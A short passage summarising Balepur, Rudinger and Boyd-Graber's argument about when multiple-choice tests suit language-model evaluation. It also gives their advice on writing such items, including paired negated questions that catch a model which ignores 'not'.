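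Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber would keep multiple choice for reading comprehension, for checking objective facts and for tasks in which a model has to compare answers, such as grading another model's work. They argue that when people or models judge free responses to typical requests instead, the judgments are hard to reproduce, easy to game and difficult to extend to every subject. For multiple-choice tests, they recommend following the item-writing rules that educators use and including pairs of questions with the same options but different answers. For example, a plain question and its negated version can share the same two options, and a model that ignores the "not" will get one of the questions wrong.
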